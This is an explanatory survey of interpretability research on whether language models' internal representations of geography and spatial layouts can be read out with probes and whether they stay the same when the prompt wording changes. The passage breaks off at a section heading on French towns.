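# Do spatial representations in language models persist when the prompt changes?

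## What would it mean for a spatial representation to persist?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. Researchers can often recover positions from the numbers the model computes as it makes a prediction, e.g. the latitude of a city, an agent's cell on a grid, or which of two objects is further to the left. They call this recoverable structure a spatial representation. A structure found under one wording of the prompt (the text the model receives) may not appear under another. Whether it persists also depends on what counts as the same structure. A city's latitude could remain recoverable under every prompt while the model stores it in a different form each time, or the form could stay constant but have no influence on the model's answers.

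### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Each has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. These models split the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into four tokens (Piet, ro, Men, nea). The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2 they used, 28 in GPT-J). An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

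Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token to another, and the other part, a small network known as an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. If x(i, ℓ) is the vector of token i after layer ℓ, and a and m are the contributions of attention and the MLP, then

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

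Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and each layer reads from it and adds to it through linear operations. Because the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, layers can keep different information in different subspaces (sets of directions), where it stays until a later layer removes it. The individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The architecture therefore doesn't reserve a coordinate for latitude or require a model to represent it along the same direction under two different prompts.

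Most studies of place names probe the residual stream at the last token of the name. Attention in these models lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the last token is the only one in the name with access to the whole name. Geva and colleagues measured how much information about the subject builds up there by taking the 50 vocabulary items scored highest from the activation and calculating the share that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's initial token vectors, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

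Place names, like personal names, have to be assembled from their tokens. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that 97% of the names in two sets of places and historical figures span more than one token in the Pythia models, with a median of three. For these names, the vector that enters the first layer at the last position represents only the final fragment. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, use the last token in most of their work, and *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) still does so for descriptions of places.

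The choice of which token to read is disputed. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can regenerate a name from a single vector. The model reproduced the name exactly in 33% of cases from the last token's initial vector, 51% from the average over the name's tokens, and 64% from the last token's activation in a middle layer. That activation therefore holds more than a blend of the name's fragments, but not always the full name. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, decodes a grid from activations averaged over all tokens of the prompt, so the average also reflects the wording of the description. Scores from studies that read different positions are not directly comparable.

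Because attention is backward-only, words after a place name cannot change the activation at the name. An experiment on that activation therefore has to vary the text before the name.

### Reading a position with a linear probe

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as latitude, from activations. The language model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a researcher runs n place names through a model, stacks the activations as the n rows of a table A, and puts the true latitudes and longitudes in a table Y. Gurnee and Tegmark find the weights W by ridge regression:

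Ŵ = argmin over W of ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. I is the identity matrix, and the predicted coordinates are AŴ.

The penalty is needed because each activation contains many numbers, between 4,096 and 8,192 in the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, and the probe has a weight for each number for every coordinate it predicts. With fewer examples than weights, countless sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly, and many of them reflect chance patterns in the sample, so only the score on examples left out of training counts as evidence. Martorell used standard linear regression, without a penalty, on Llama-3.1-8B, and all his probes fitted their training data perfectly.

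The formula as written also leaves out the intercept, a constant that shifts all the probe's predictions up or down together. Barenholtz includes one, and scikit-learn's *Ridge*, a standard Python implementation, does so by default. The intercept determines how well a probe predicts after some changes of prompt.

Two measures describe how well a probe does. The first, R², is the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for:

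R² = 1 − u/v

Here u is the sum of squared errors and v is the sum of squared distances between the true values and their mean. Perfect predictions score 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. The score has no lower limit. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score*, the true values are 1, 2, 3. The predictions 2, 2, 2 score 0, and the predictions 3, 2, 1 score −3.

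Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) compares only the order of the values. It is 1 if the probe puts all places in the right order from south to north and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. Placing every city ten degrees too far north lowers a probe's R² but doesn't change its rank correlation. Gurnee and Tegmark report both measures.

However, a score of 0 is not always the right baseline. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recovers the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections from a trained network with R² = 0.988. The same procedure recovered about half of the variation from a network of the same design with random weights (R² = 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude).

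Some studies examine the activations without first training a probe, by finding their principal components. These are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, in decreasing order of variance. Structure that appears in the first few components accounts for a large part of the differences between the activations.

### Three kinds of space

Studies of "space" in language models concern quite different things, one of which is real geography. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, extracted a world map from Llama-2. When a prompt mentions Los Angeles, it supplies only the name, and the model must have learned the location in training. Since the location is constant, any change in how the model represents it must come from the surrounding text.

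Other studies describe a scene or a grid in the prompt. Martorell places an agent and a goal on a 5×5 grid and conveys the same positions in six formats, from explicit coordinates to prose. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues decode the positions of objects in synthetic scenes (*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, 2025). An, Yang and colleagues use chains of relations ("A left of B, B above C"), changes of viewpoint, and sequences of moves from a starting point (*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, 2026). The model cannot have learned these positions in training, but one can ask whether two descriptions of the same arrangement produce the same internal code.

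A prompt can also imply a layout without mentioning space. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assign unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" to the points of a grid, then give the model a random walk, a long sequence in which each word is a neighbour on the grid of the one before. The model can infer the grid only from which words follow which. Because the prompt creates the structure, persistence concerns both whether the words' familiar relations survive the new layout and whether that layout outlasts the passage that introduced it.

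A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others. A model could encode cities the same way across prompts and still encode a grid differently for every format.

### Four tests of persistence

Persistence here means persistence across prompts. An and colleagues call spatial representations "transient" partly because of a change across layers: their probes do best in the middle layers and much worse near the last. A researcher can check four things to test for persistence across prompts.

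1. A refitted probe still works. The researcher changes the prompt, collects new activations and trains a new probe on them. A good score on held-out examples shows that the information is present under the new prompt.
2. A transferred probe works. The researcher trains the probe under one prompt and applies it, with its weights unchanged, to activations from another. A good score shows that one code serves both prompts.
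3. The structure stays among the leading principal components. The researcher computes the components under the new prompt and looks for the layout in the first few.
4. The model still relies on it. The researcher switches off a unit or direction (ablation) or adds a chosen vector to the activations (steering), and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the next. The refitted probe and the transferred one can give different results even in a model with only two numbers per activation.

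In a hypothetical example, three cities have latitudes y = −1, 0 and 1. The model stores each city as (y, 0) under prompt A, (0, y) under prompt B and (y + 3, 0) under prompt C. A probe refitted for each prompt, with an intercept and a negligible penalty, predicts all three latitudes exactly, so R² = 1 every time. Prompt C requires the intercept because the probe has to subtract 3 from the first number. Without an intercept, the best fit under prompt C would have an R² of only about 0.07.

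The probe fitted on prompt A has weights 1 and 0, so it outputs the first number. (Any second weight would fit prompt A equally well, since the second number is always 0 there, but the ridge penalty makes it 0.) Applied unchanged to prompt B, this probe outputs 0 for every city, which is the mean latitude, so R² is 0 even though the latitudes are still fully present. Under prompt C it outputs 2, 3 and 4, which puts the cities in the correct order, but each prediction is off by 3. The squared errors add up to 27 and the total variation is 2, so R² = 1 − 27/2 = −12.5.

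The table adds a fourth prompt, D, which reverses the direction of the code.

| Prompt | Stored as | R², refitted probe | Output of the probe from A | R², probe from A | Rank correlation | R² after subtracting each prompt's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (y, 0) | 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, y) | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined (all tied) | 0 |
| C | (y + 3, 0) | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | −12.5 | 1 | 1 |
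| D | (−y, 0) | 1 | 1, 0, −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

The size of a negative R² does not reliably show how much the code has changed. Prompt C gets by far the worst score, though its code differs from A's only by a constant shift. Subtracting the average activation under each prompt before applying the probe removes the shift and returns R² to 1. Prompt D gets a less negative score, but its code places northern locations in the south, and subtracting the mean does not correct this.

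Such reversals do occur, at least outside the spatial domain. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in an empty context. After a short exchange that declared it "opposite day", the non-factual answers lay closer to the factual end than the factual answers did.

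scikit-learn's *explained_variance_score* offers a simple check for shifts. It is similar to R² but ignores a constant offset, so it would give the transferred probe a 1 under prompt C. A large gap between the two measures points to a shift. This check would help interpret Martorell's transfer scores, some of which are so negative that his chart cuts off the colour scale at −15. Scores that low could reflect a shift, a reversal, an unrelated code or a stretch. If a prompt stored the cities as (10y, 0), for example, the probe from A would score −80 with the order intact, and subtracting the mean would not fix this.

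Subtracting each prompt's mean is safe here because all prompts contain the same three cities. If one prompt had mostly northern cities and another had mostly southern ones, the means would differ because of geography, and subtracting them would remove part of the signal.

In either case, a failed transfer is not evidence that the information is gone. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) draws this conclusion from probes for a non-spatial task. In networks with random weights, probes with frozen weights were right in 20.6–28.9% of cases on new numbered text and 11.1–12.2% on the same text without numbering. The paper treats the drop as a limit on how far the probes generalise and leaves open what a new probe might recover.

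A probe can transfer between prompts even if the structure is not among the leading principal components. Suppose the model represents the cities as (y, 0, s) under two prompts, where s is unrelated to latitude and takes the values 10, −20 and 10. A probe trained under one prompt works perfectly under the other. But s accounts for 600 of the 602 units of total variation, so the first principal component runs along s, and a probe restricted to that component scores 0. A probe can also fail to transfer even though latitude is the first principal component under both prompts. This happens with A and B because the component points in a different direction under each.

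Park and colleagues observed something similar to the buried code when they arranged the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The usual weekly cycle stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new ring. A structure's absence from the top components is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores it.

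A representation's prominence is also weak evidence that the model uses it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the model's response to a given context, and inert if researchers can decode it but the model does not use it in that context. They gave models random walks like those of Park and colleagues. The geometry of the activations matched the grid about equally well whether the walk was in the user's message or in an opening that the researchers had written for the model's response. But the models struggled to continue the walk when it was in the user's message, while they continued it reliably when it was in the response.

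This can happen in the two-number model. A later layer has fixed weights, as a transferred probe does. If that layer uses only the first number, latitude affects the output under prompt A but not under prompt B, even though latitude is the largest direction of variation under both prompts and a refitted probe scores 1 under both. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the related concern that their own probes might combine simpler features that the model uses separately.

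Showing that a model relies on a representation requires an intervention. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two competing layouts in one prompt and found both layouts in the activations at once, in perpendicular sets of principal components. Adding a vector that represents the difference between the layouts moved the model's predictions in the intended direction. Other vectors of the same length and vectors built from shuffled labels did not, so the effect is unlikely to be due to the vector's size alone.

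A negative result from an intervention is harder to interpret. When Martorell switched off the units that tracked the agent's position under all six formats, the model navigated the grid no worse than before. The model may not need position, or it may have other copies of that information. Martorell favours the second explanation and suggests that units specific to one format are enough for the task.

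## Can the positions of real places be read out of a language model?

Early probes could locate real places only roughly. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, put the names of 3,527 large cities into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and trained probes on five small models (two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and GPT-2) to predict where the cities are. The predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average, which is often close enough to identify the right continent but not much more.

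To check whether their probes had found anything, Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the cities, trained the probes again and compared the errors. With a linear probe, the error on the real coordinates was 36.4% lower than on the shuffled ones for GPT-2 and 55.5% lower for the larger BERT. But it was also 49.8% lower for Word2Vec, a static word embedding that has one fixed vector per word regardless of context. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a limited amount of geography from which words occur together.

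### The Llama-2 map

Gurnee and Tegmark got much better results from Llama-2, a family of models released in 2023 and since superseded. The largest Llama-2 model has 70 billion parameters (learned weights), about 200 times as many as the largest model in the earlier study.

They built three datasets of place names. The world set has 39,585 cities, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They dropped places whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, so the set favours well-known places and the English-speaking world. The US set has 29,997 names and adds counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York set has 19,838 names from the city's records, including schools, churches, bridges and public housing.

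About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Because the probe reads the last token, it would often have read the activation at a word like "Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark therefore changed such names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County". This moves the state away from the token they probe, but attention can still carry information about the state to that token.

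They ran each name through the model, either alone or after a short prompt, and fitted a ridge probe at every layer. They held out a fifth of the world names for testing. For New York, they kept all the buildings of one complex, such as a university or an airport, on the same side of the split, so that a probe could not locate a test building using a neighbour's name from the training set.

The table gives R² on the test places at a layer 60% of the way through each model. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 hidden units.

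| Model | World, linear | World, nonlinear | US, linear | US, nonlinear | New York, linear | New York, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.219 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

The linear probe recovers nearly everything that the more flexible nonlinear probe does. The nonlinear probe never gains more than 0.020 over the linear one, and in New York it does worse for all three models, perhaps because it overfits.

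An R² of 0.911 still implies a considerable typical error. The root-mean-square error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the coordinates, so for the 70B model it is about 30% of the spread of the world's places. For New York, it is about 80% of the spread of the places there. The two scores are not comparable as measures of precision, because the places in the world set lie thousands of kilometres apart and those in the New York set only a few.

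Absolute errors can mislead within a single dataset too. An error of 500 km matters more on the US East Coast, where places are dense, than in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also report a proximity error. If pᵢ is the true location of place i and qᵢ the probe's prediction for it, then

proximity error of i = share of places j for which qⱼ is closer to pᵢ than qᵢ is

If the probe's predictions for 7% of places land closer to Lisbon than its prediction for Lisbon does, Lisbon's error is 0.07. The lowest possible error is zero, and random predictions average 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error was 0.071 across countries, 0.121 across US states and 0.262 across New York's boroughs.

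### Cities, lakes and buildings

A probe trained on a mixture of places could be adding up separate latitude codes, one for cities and another for lakes. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of place out of the training data and tested the probe on that type. With the 70B model, the proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 on the world set, from 0.173 to 0.203 on the US set and from 0.266 to 0.322 in New York. The smaller models showed similar increases.

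The probe works nearly as well on types of place it wasn't trained on, so the model must encode the positions of different types in largely the same way. The test is slightly limited because it never left out a type that made up most of the data. On the world set, the probe was always trained on cities and other populated places. Its error more than doubles when a whole country is left out.

### How much the spelling gives away

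Some of the score in the table does not depend on the language model, because names often contain clues to their location, such as a state, a borough or a street number. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well these clues predict location by training predictors only on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. He used the same names and split as Gurnee and Tegmark, and his rerun of their New York probe on Llama-2-7B gave almost the same score (0.218 against 0.219).

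Spelling alone reached an R² of 0.61 on the world set, 0.46 on the US set and 0.33 in New York. Garg treats this as a floor and calculates how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the probe covers:

share recovered = (R² of the probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

On the world set, the share is 0.70 for the 7B model and 0.77 for the 70B model. On the US set, it is 0.63 and 0.75, respectively. A better spelling-based predictor would raise the floor and lower these shares. Static word embeddings also reach about 0.50 to 0.59 on the world set, according to Barenholtz, which is no better than spelling.

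The world and US results pass Garg's check, but the New York scores do not, so they are no evidence of a city map. The 7B model's score of 0.219 is below the floor, and the 70B model's 0.359 is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that the largest model's advantage was greatest in New York, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. Garg points out that a larger model may just make better use of borough names and numbers.

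### Larger models, uneven maps

The improvement with size also appears in model families other than Llama-2. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) ran the world set through about a dozen families, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, BERT and Llama-2. They asked "Where is X in the world?" and probed the last token of the name. In models that read from left to right, the only words besides the name that could affect the activation were "Where is". Even tiny models yielded a recognisable map, and R² rose steadily with size within the families.

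Factors other than model size also affect how well positions can be read out. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, scored as well as a Pythia model three times its size. The multilingual XLM-R did worse than comparable models, although its training text presumably covered more of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark found a large gap between Llama-2 and Pythia and suspected that training data was the cause, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

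Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to work with. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out as an explanation by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and found that scores fell slightly. This control is weak because the copy gives a linear probe no new information, and in ridge regression its only effect is to halve the penalty. Reducing every model's activations to the same number of dimensions would have been a better test.

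The maps are more accurate for some regions than others. For Pythia-1B, the error was lowest around the latitudes of North America and Europe and high in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but errors fell proportionally less in the badly mapped countries. Godey and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country has the same error and approaches 1 if a few countries account for nearly all the error. The coefficient rose with model size.

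A likely reason is how often the training text mentions a place. Godey and colleagues counted country names in a sample of the text used to train Pythia and found about 15 million mentions. Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries that were mentioned more often, although the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. The population of the place made no difference. They counted countries because place names are too ambiguous. A search for the Swiss town of Fully, for example, would also find every use of the English word "fully". The evidence is therefore more direct for obscure countries than for obscure towns, but the same explanation would fit the low scores for New York, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to the obscurity of most of the places there.

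### A globe instead of an atlas

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets for a linear probe. Fiji and Samoa are near neighbours, but one lies at about 178° east and the other at about 172° west, at opposite ends of the scale. The forum post *There is a globe in your LLM* avoids this by training the probe to predict a point in three dimensions. For latitude φ and longitude λ, on a globe of radius 1, the target is

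x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

The post used activations from 70% of the way through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was given Gurnee and Tegmark's place names with no text before each name. On a held-out fifth of the places, the average distance between the true and predicted points, measured straight through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 km), roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

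The figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the post first removed the roughly 7,000 of 40,000 places whose country the model could not name. The model would presumably have located these places least accurately.

The shape a probe recovers depends in part on the shape the researcher trained it to produce, so the result does not mean that the model stores a globe rather than a flat map. Latitude is a curved function of z, the coordinate along the globe's axis, so no single linear code can yield both exactly, but a probe can approximate either from an activation with thousands of numbers.

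*Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) found a similar shape for the night sky in a larger model, Mistral Large 2. The activations for 38 stars and constellations formed a sphere that matched their positions in the sky. The prompts contained only the name of each object and a question about what lies close to it, with no coordinates.

### Looking for geography without fitting coordinates

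Every probe so far learned from true coordinates, so it could have supplied some of the geography itself. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, took another approach and looked for spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. They measured it with a standard statistic, Moran's I:

I = (n / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

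Here xᵢ is the value of one number in the activation (one neuron, in their terms) for place i, x̄ is its mean over all n places, wᵢⱼ is a weight that is positive if i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Suppose four towns lie along a road and only adjacent towns are neighbours. If a neuron has the values 1, 1, −1, −1, then I is 1/3. If the values alternate (1, −1, 1, −1), I is −1. When there are many places, values with no spatial pattern give an I near 0.

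De Sabbata and colleagues ran 20,343 place names from the UK, Italy and four US states around New York through Mistral-7B-Instruct. They recorded the activations of 4,096 neurons at each of three layers, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. Of the 12,288 neurons, 1,841 (14.98%) had a statistically significant Moran's I of at least 0.3.

This percentage is hard to interpret because each prompt gave the region after the place name, to distinguish, say, Liverpool in England from Liverpool in New York. The prompts for places in Northern Ireland therefore all contained the words "Northern Ireland", which entered the average and made neighbouring places look alike whether or not the model represented their locations. Indeed, one of the most strongly autocorrelated neurons had high values throughout Northern Ireland and New York State.

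However, the same neuron's activation also rose steadily from northern to southern Italy, and the Italian prompts named only the province. Shared words cannot easily explain a gradient across many provinces, so patterns at a geographic scale that the prompts do not mention are better evidence of spatial representation.

Single neurons often responded to several unrelated areas. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer. This is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features, most of which should be zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the original from them. If a is the activation and f the list of features, then

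f = TopK(ReLU(W₁a + b₁)), â = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. Training makes the reconstruction â as close to a as possible. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing. The study's autoencoder had 32,768 features, with k set to 2,048.

Some features did follow recognisable regions. One was high throughout southern Italy, an area no prompt had named, and low everywhere else. Another picked out large cities such as London, New York and Milan. But a third was high around both Venice and Liverpool, for no clear reason.

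Only 67 features, or 0.2%, passed the test for autocorrelation, which De Sabbata and colleagues took as a sign that the model represents geography in a sparse and diffuse way. Another of their figures suggests a different reading. 99.53% of the features were zero for every place name, so only about 154 were ever active, and 67 is more than 40% of those. The number of active features never reached the limit of 2,048. The autoencoder was meant to spread 4,096 numbers over a larger set of features, but it compressed them into about 154. De Sabbata and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it provides little evidence of how many spatial features the model has.

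### Newer models and finer scales

More recent studies test newer models, but on different targets, so they do not show whether scores on the world set have continued to rise. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters about pairs of electoral wards in UK cities, for example whether one lies west of the other or shares a border with it. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts of direction, distance and topology from most of the models and generalised to a region left out of training, but they did consistently worse on the Mistral models. Since the questions themselves contain relations such as "west of", these results are weaker evidence about where a model locates the wards.

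*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* studies single cities, the scale at which Llama-2 failed. It probes gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B for the coordinates of places in Los Angeles and London, using descriptions from Airbnb listings. Fine-tuning (further training) the models on pairs of locations and descriptions reduced the probing errors. When the researchers gave the models points on a grid before fine-tuning and grouped the resulting activations by similarity, the groups were scattered over the city almost at random, apart from weak horizontal and vertical bands that probably came from the digits of the coordinates.

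A small test of the models' answers is consistent with this. Given the coordinates of seven places in Los Angeles, the original Gemma model estimated the distance to the airport as 14.1 miles for the closest place and 15.1 miles for the furthest. The true distances were 1.3 and 21.3 miles.

The lower errors after fine-tuning do not prove that the models had acquired a map of the city. The descriptions used to test the probes came from the same data as the fine-tuning, and some versions of the models had seen the exact coordinates next to each description, so they could do well from memory. One version saw coordinates only as a continuous numerical encoding, never as text, and often did as well or better. Its results are harder to explain by memorised pairs of words and numbers.

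Models from 2025 also did far better with countries than with cities when *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether they could match coordinates to places. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81.1% of the time and the city 12.9%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro the figures were 96.5% and 23.0%.

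## Does the text around a place name change what can be read out?

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama compute each token's activation from that token and the ones before it. For a single attention head (one of several that work side by side in a layer), and leaving out a rescaling step, the update to token i at layer ℓ is

a(i, ℓ) = Σ over j ≤ i of αᵢⱼ V x(j, ℓ−1)

V is a matrix of learned weights. The numbers αᵢⱼ are positive, add up to 1 and set how much token j contributes to token i. The sum stops at j = i, so later tokens contribute nothing. The same rule applies in earlier layers, so later tokens can't affect token i indirectly either. At the start of a text, the word "Paris" therefore has exactly the same activations in "Paris, Texas" as in "Paris, France". The two texts first differ at their last word, so the model can represent two different cities only from that word on.

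A question can change the activation at "Paris" only if its words come before the name, as in "Where is Paris?" but not "Paris: where is it?"

BERT and other encoders, by contrast, attend in both directions, so in Godey and colleagues' prompt, "Where is X in the world?", they could also use the words after the name. The direction of attention also matters for studies that average over the prompt. *More than Correlation* (2023) averages the activations of all tokens in a sentence of the form "The latitude and longitude of <city> is". In DeBERTa, an encoder, every token's activation can carry information about the city, whereas in GPT-Neo, which processes text from left to right, the activations before the city name are the same for every city.

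### Why store a location before anyone asks for it?

A left-to-right model has to process a name before it has met the question. The way it is trained gives it a reason to prepare. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token wₜ. The activation at "Lisbon" influences the prediction of the word right after it and, through attention, the prediction of every word after that. A text about Lisbon may go on to mention the river, the language, the weather or the drive to Madrid. Whenever one of these depends on where Lisbon is, having the location ready at the name lowers the loss. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that a model has an incentive to build, at each name, a representation that suits any later question.

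The argument also gives some reason to expect a stable code. Later tokens read from the name through the same matrix V whatever text comes before the name, so they can use the location more easily if it is always encoded the same way.

But this is only an incentive, because the model can also retrieve the place's identity at a later token and recall the fact there. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) used causal tracing to locate where four large models process facts about cities. This method restores parts of a disrupted computation to see which of them bring back the right answer. It highlighted two stages, one in the middle layers at the tokens of the name, where the model may be working out which entity the name refers to, and a later one where it recalls the attribute. If some of the recall happens after the name, the name's own activation need not contain everything the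 model can recall about the place.

Text before the name complicates the argument further. Once a model has read "What is the latitude and longitude of", it no longer needs to encode facts for every possible question, so it could represent the location more strongly and other facts less strongly. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### Questions, hints, random tokens and capitals

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this on all three sizes of Llama-2. They put different texts before each place name and compared how well linear probes predicted the locations of held-out places.

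| What the model received | Effect on R² compared with the name alone |
|---|---|
| A request for the fact, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of", then the name | Little or none |
| A question that also says the place is in the US or in New York, then the name | Little or none |
| Ten random tokens, drawn afresh for each name, then the name | Marked drop |
| The name in full capitals | Smaller drop |

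Gurnee and Tegmark used the hints only for the US and New York datasets, and names in all capitals only for some datasets. The paper plots R² by layer without stating how large the drops are, but they write that they were surprised that the random tokens lowered it.

The results show no sign that asking for a location reveals information that could not otherwise be read out. This fits the argument from training, since if a model already encodes information for any question that might follow, putting the question first adds little.

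The hints were meant for ambiguous names such as "City Hall". Their failure to help is less informative because Gurnee and Tegmark had already removed much of the ambiguity. They dropped duplicate names of cities and counties (the US has 31 Washington Counties, for example) unless one of the places had at least twice the population of the next largest. They also moved the state to the front of many names, so even the "name alone" often included a hint. For New York, where the probes did no better than spelling, the model may have had no spatial representation for a hint to bring out.

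A hint such as a state name could matter more in less carefully cleaned data. For example, *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) reports that, in written answers, models placed "Albany" sometimes in New York and sometimes in California when no state was named.

The only notable improvement came from a related test on dates, which moved the probe by one token instead of changing the wording. Gurnee and Tegmark probed newspaper headlines at the last token and at a period they had added after it, and the period gave better predictions of the publication date. They suggest that models store a summary of the sentence at periods.

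### Did each prompt get its own probe?

The interpretation of the result depends on whether Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a new probe for each prompt or applied one probe to all of them. They write that they created "new activation datasets" for the prompts, and their methods section describes fitting a probe to an activation dataset, so they probably fitted a new probe for each prompt. They report no score for a probe trained under one prompt and tested under another.

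On this reading, the representations pass the first test of persistence, at least for sensible prompts, but the experiment leaves the second untested. It shows that location remains about equally easy to decode when a question comes before the name. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that the representations are "robust to prompting variations", because the curves would look the same even if latitude lay along one direction for bare names and another after a question.

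However, refitting the probe makes the random-token result more informative. A refitted probe can adjust if the model encodes location along different directions, so a drop in its score means that location has become harder to read linearly from the activation.

### Why random tokens might hurt

Length alone is unlikely to be the reason. Attention weights add up to 1, so ten irrelevant tokens could draw attention away from the tokens in the name. But "What is the latitude and longitude of" adds nearly as many tokens and doesn't make the location harder to read out.

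The random tokens may interfere with how the model combines the tokens of a name. Barenholtz found that nearly all of these names span several tokens in the Pythia models, and Llama-2 also has to combine fragments of names, though it splits words differently. Gurnee and Tegmark explain the effect of capitals this way, since "LOS ANGELES" is a different sequence of tokens from "Los Angeles" and appears less often in the training data. They don't extend the explanation to the random tokens, but it could apply there too. If early layers join neighbouring fragments into words, they may join a random token to the beginning of the name. In that case, single-token names should be affected least, and a line break between the random tokens and the name should prevent much of the interference. Gurnee and Tegmark report neither comparison.

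The model may also retrieve less information about a name when the text before it makes no sense. After gibberish, "Lincoln" could be a town, a president or part of a computer file, whereas a question about latitude makes it clear that the name refers to a place.

There is a third possibility, which has more to do with the design of the experiment. Each name got its own random tokens, while the question was the same for all names. A fixed question can shift every activation by a similar amount, and the probe's intercept can absorb the shift. Random tokens push each activation in a different direction. Suppose the probe can read only the sum y + n, where y is the latitude and n is the effect of the preceding text, unrelated to latitude. The best possible score is then

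R² = var(y) / (var(y) + var(n))

If n is the same for every name, its variance is 0 and R² is 1. If its variance is a quarter of the latitude's, R² cannot exceed 0.8. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so a probe can partly avoid the directions that the random tokens affect. R² should therefore fall less than in this example, though it may still fall.

Putting the same ten random tokens before every name would separate this explanation from the other two. If the score recovered, the cause of the drop would be the tokens' variety, not their lack of meaning. That would be more worrying for anyone using a probe on ordinary text, where almost every mention of a place has different words before it. Gurnee and Tegmark's sensible prompts each repeat one sentence thousands of times, so they don't show how well a probe works when the preceding words vary.

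### French towns: when a question does help

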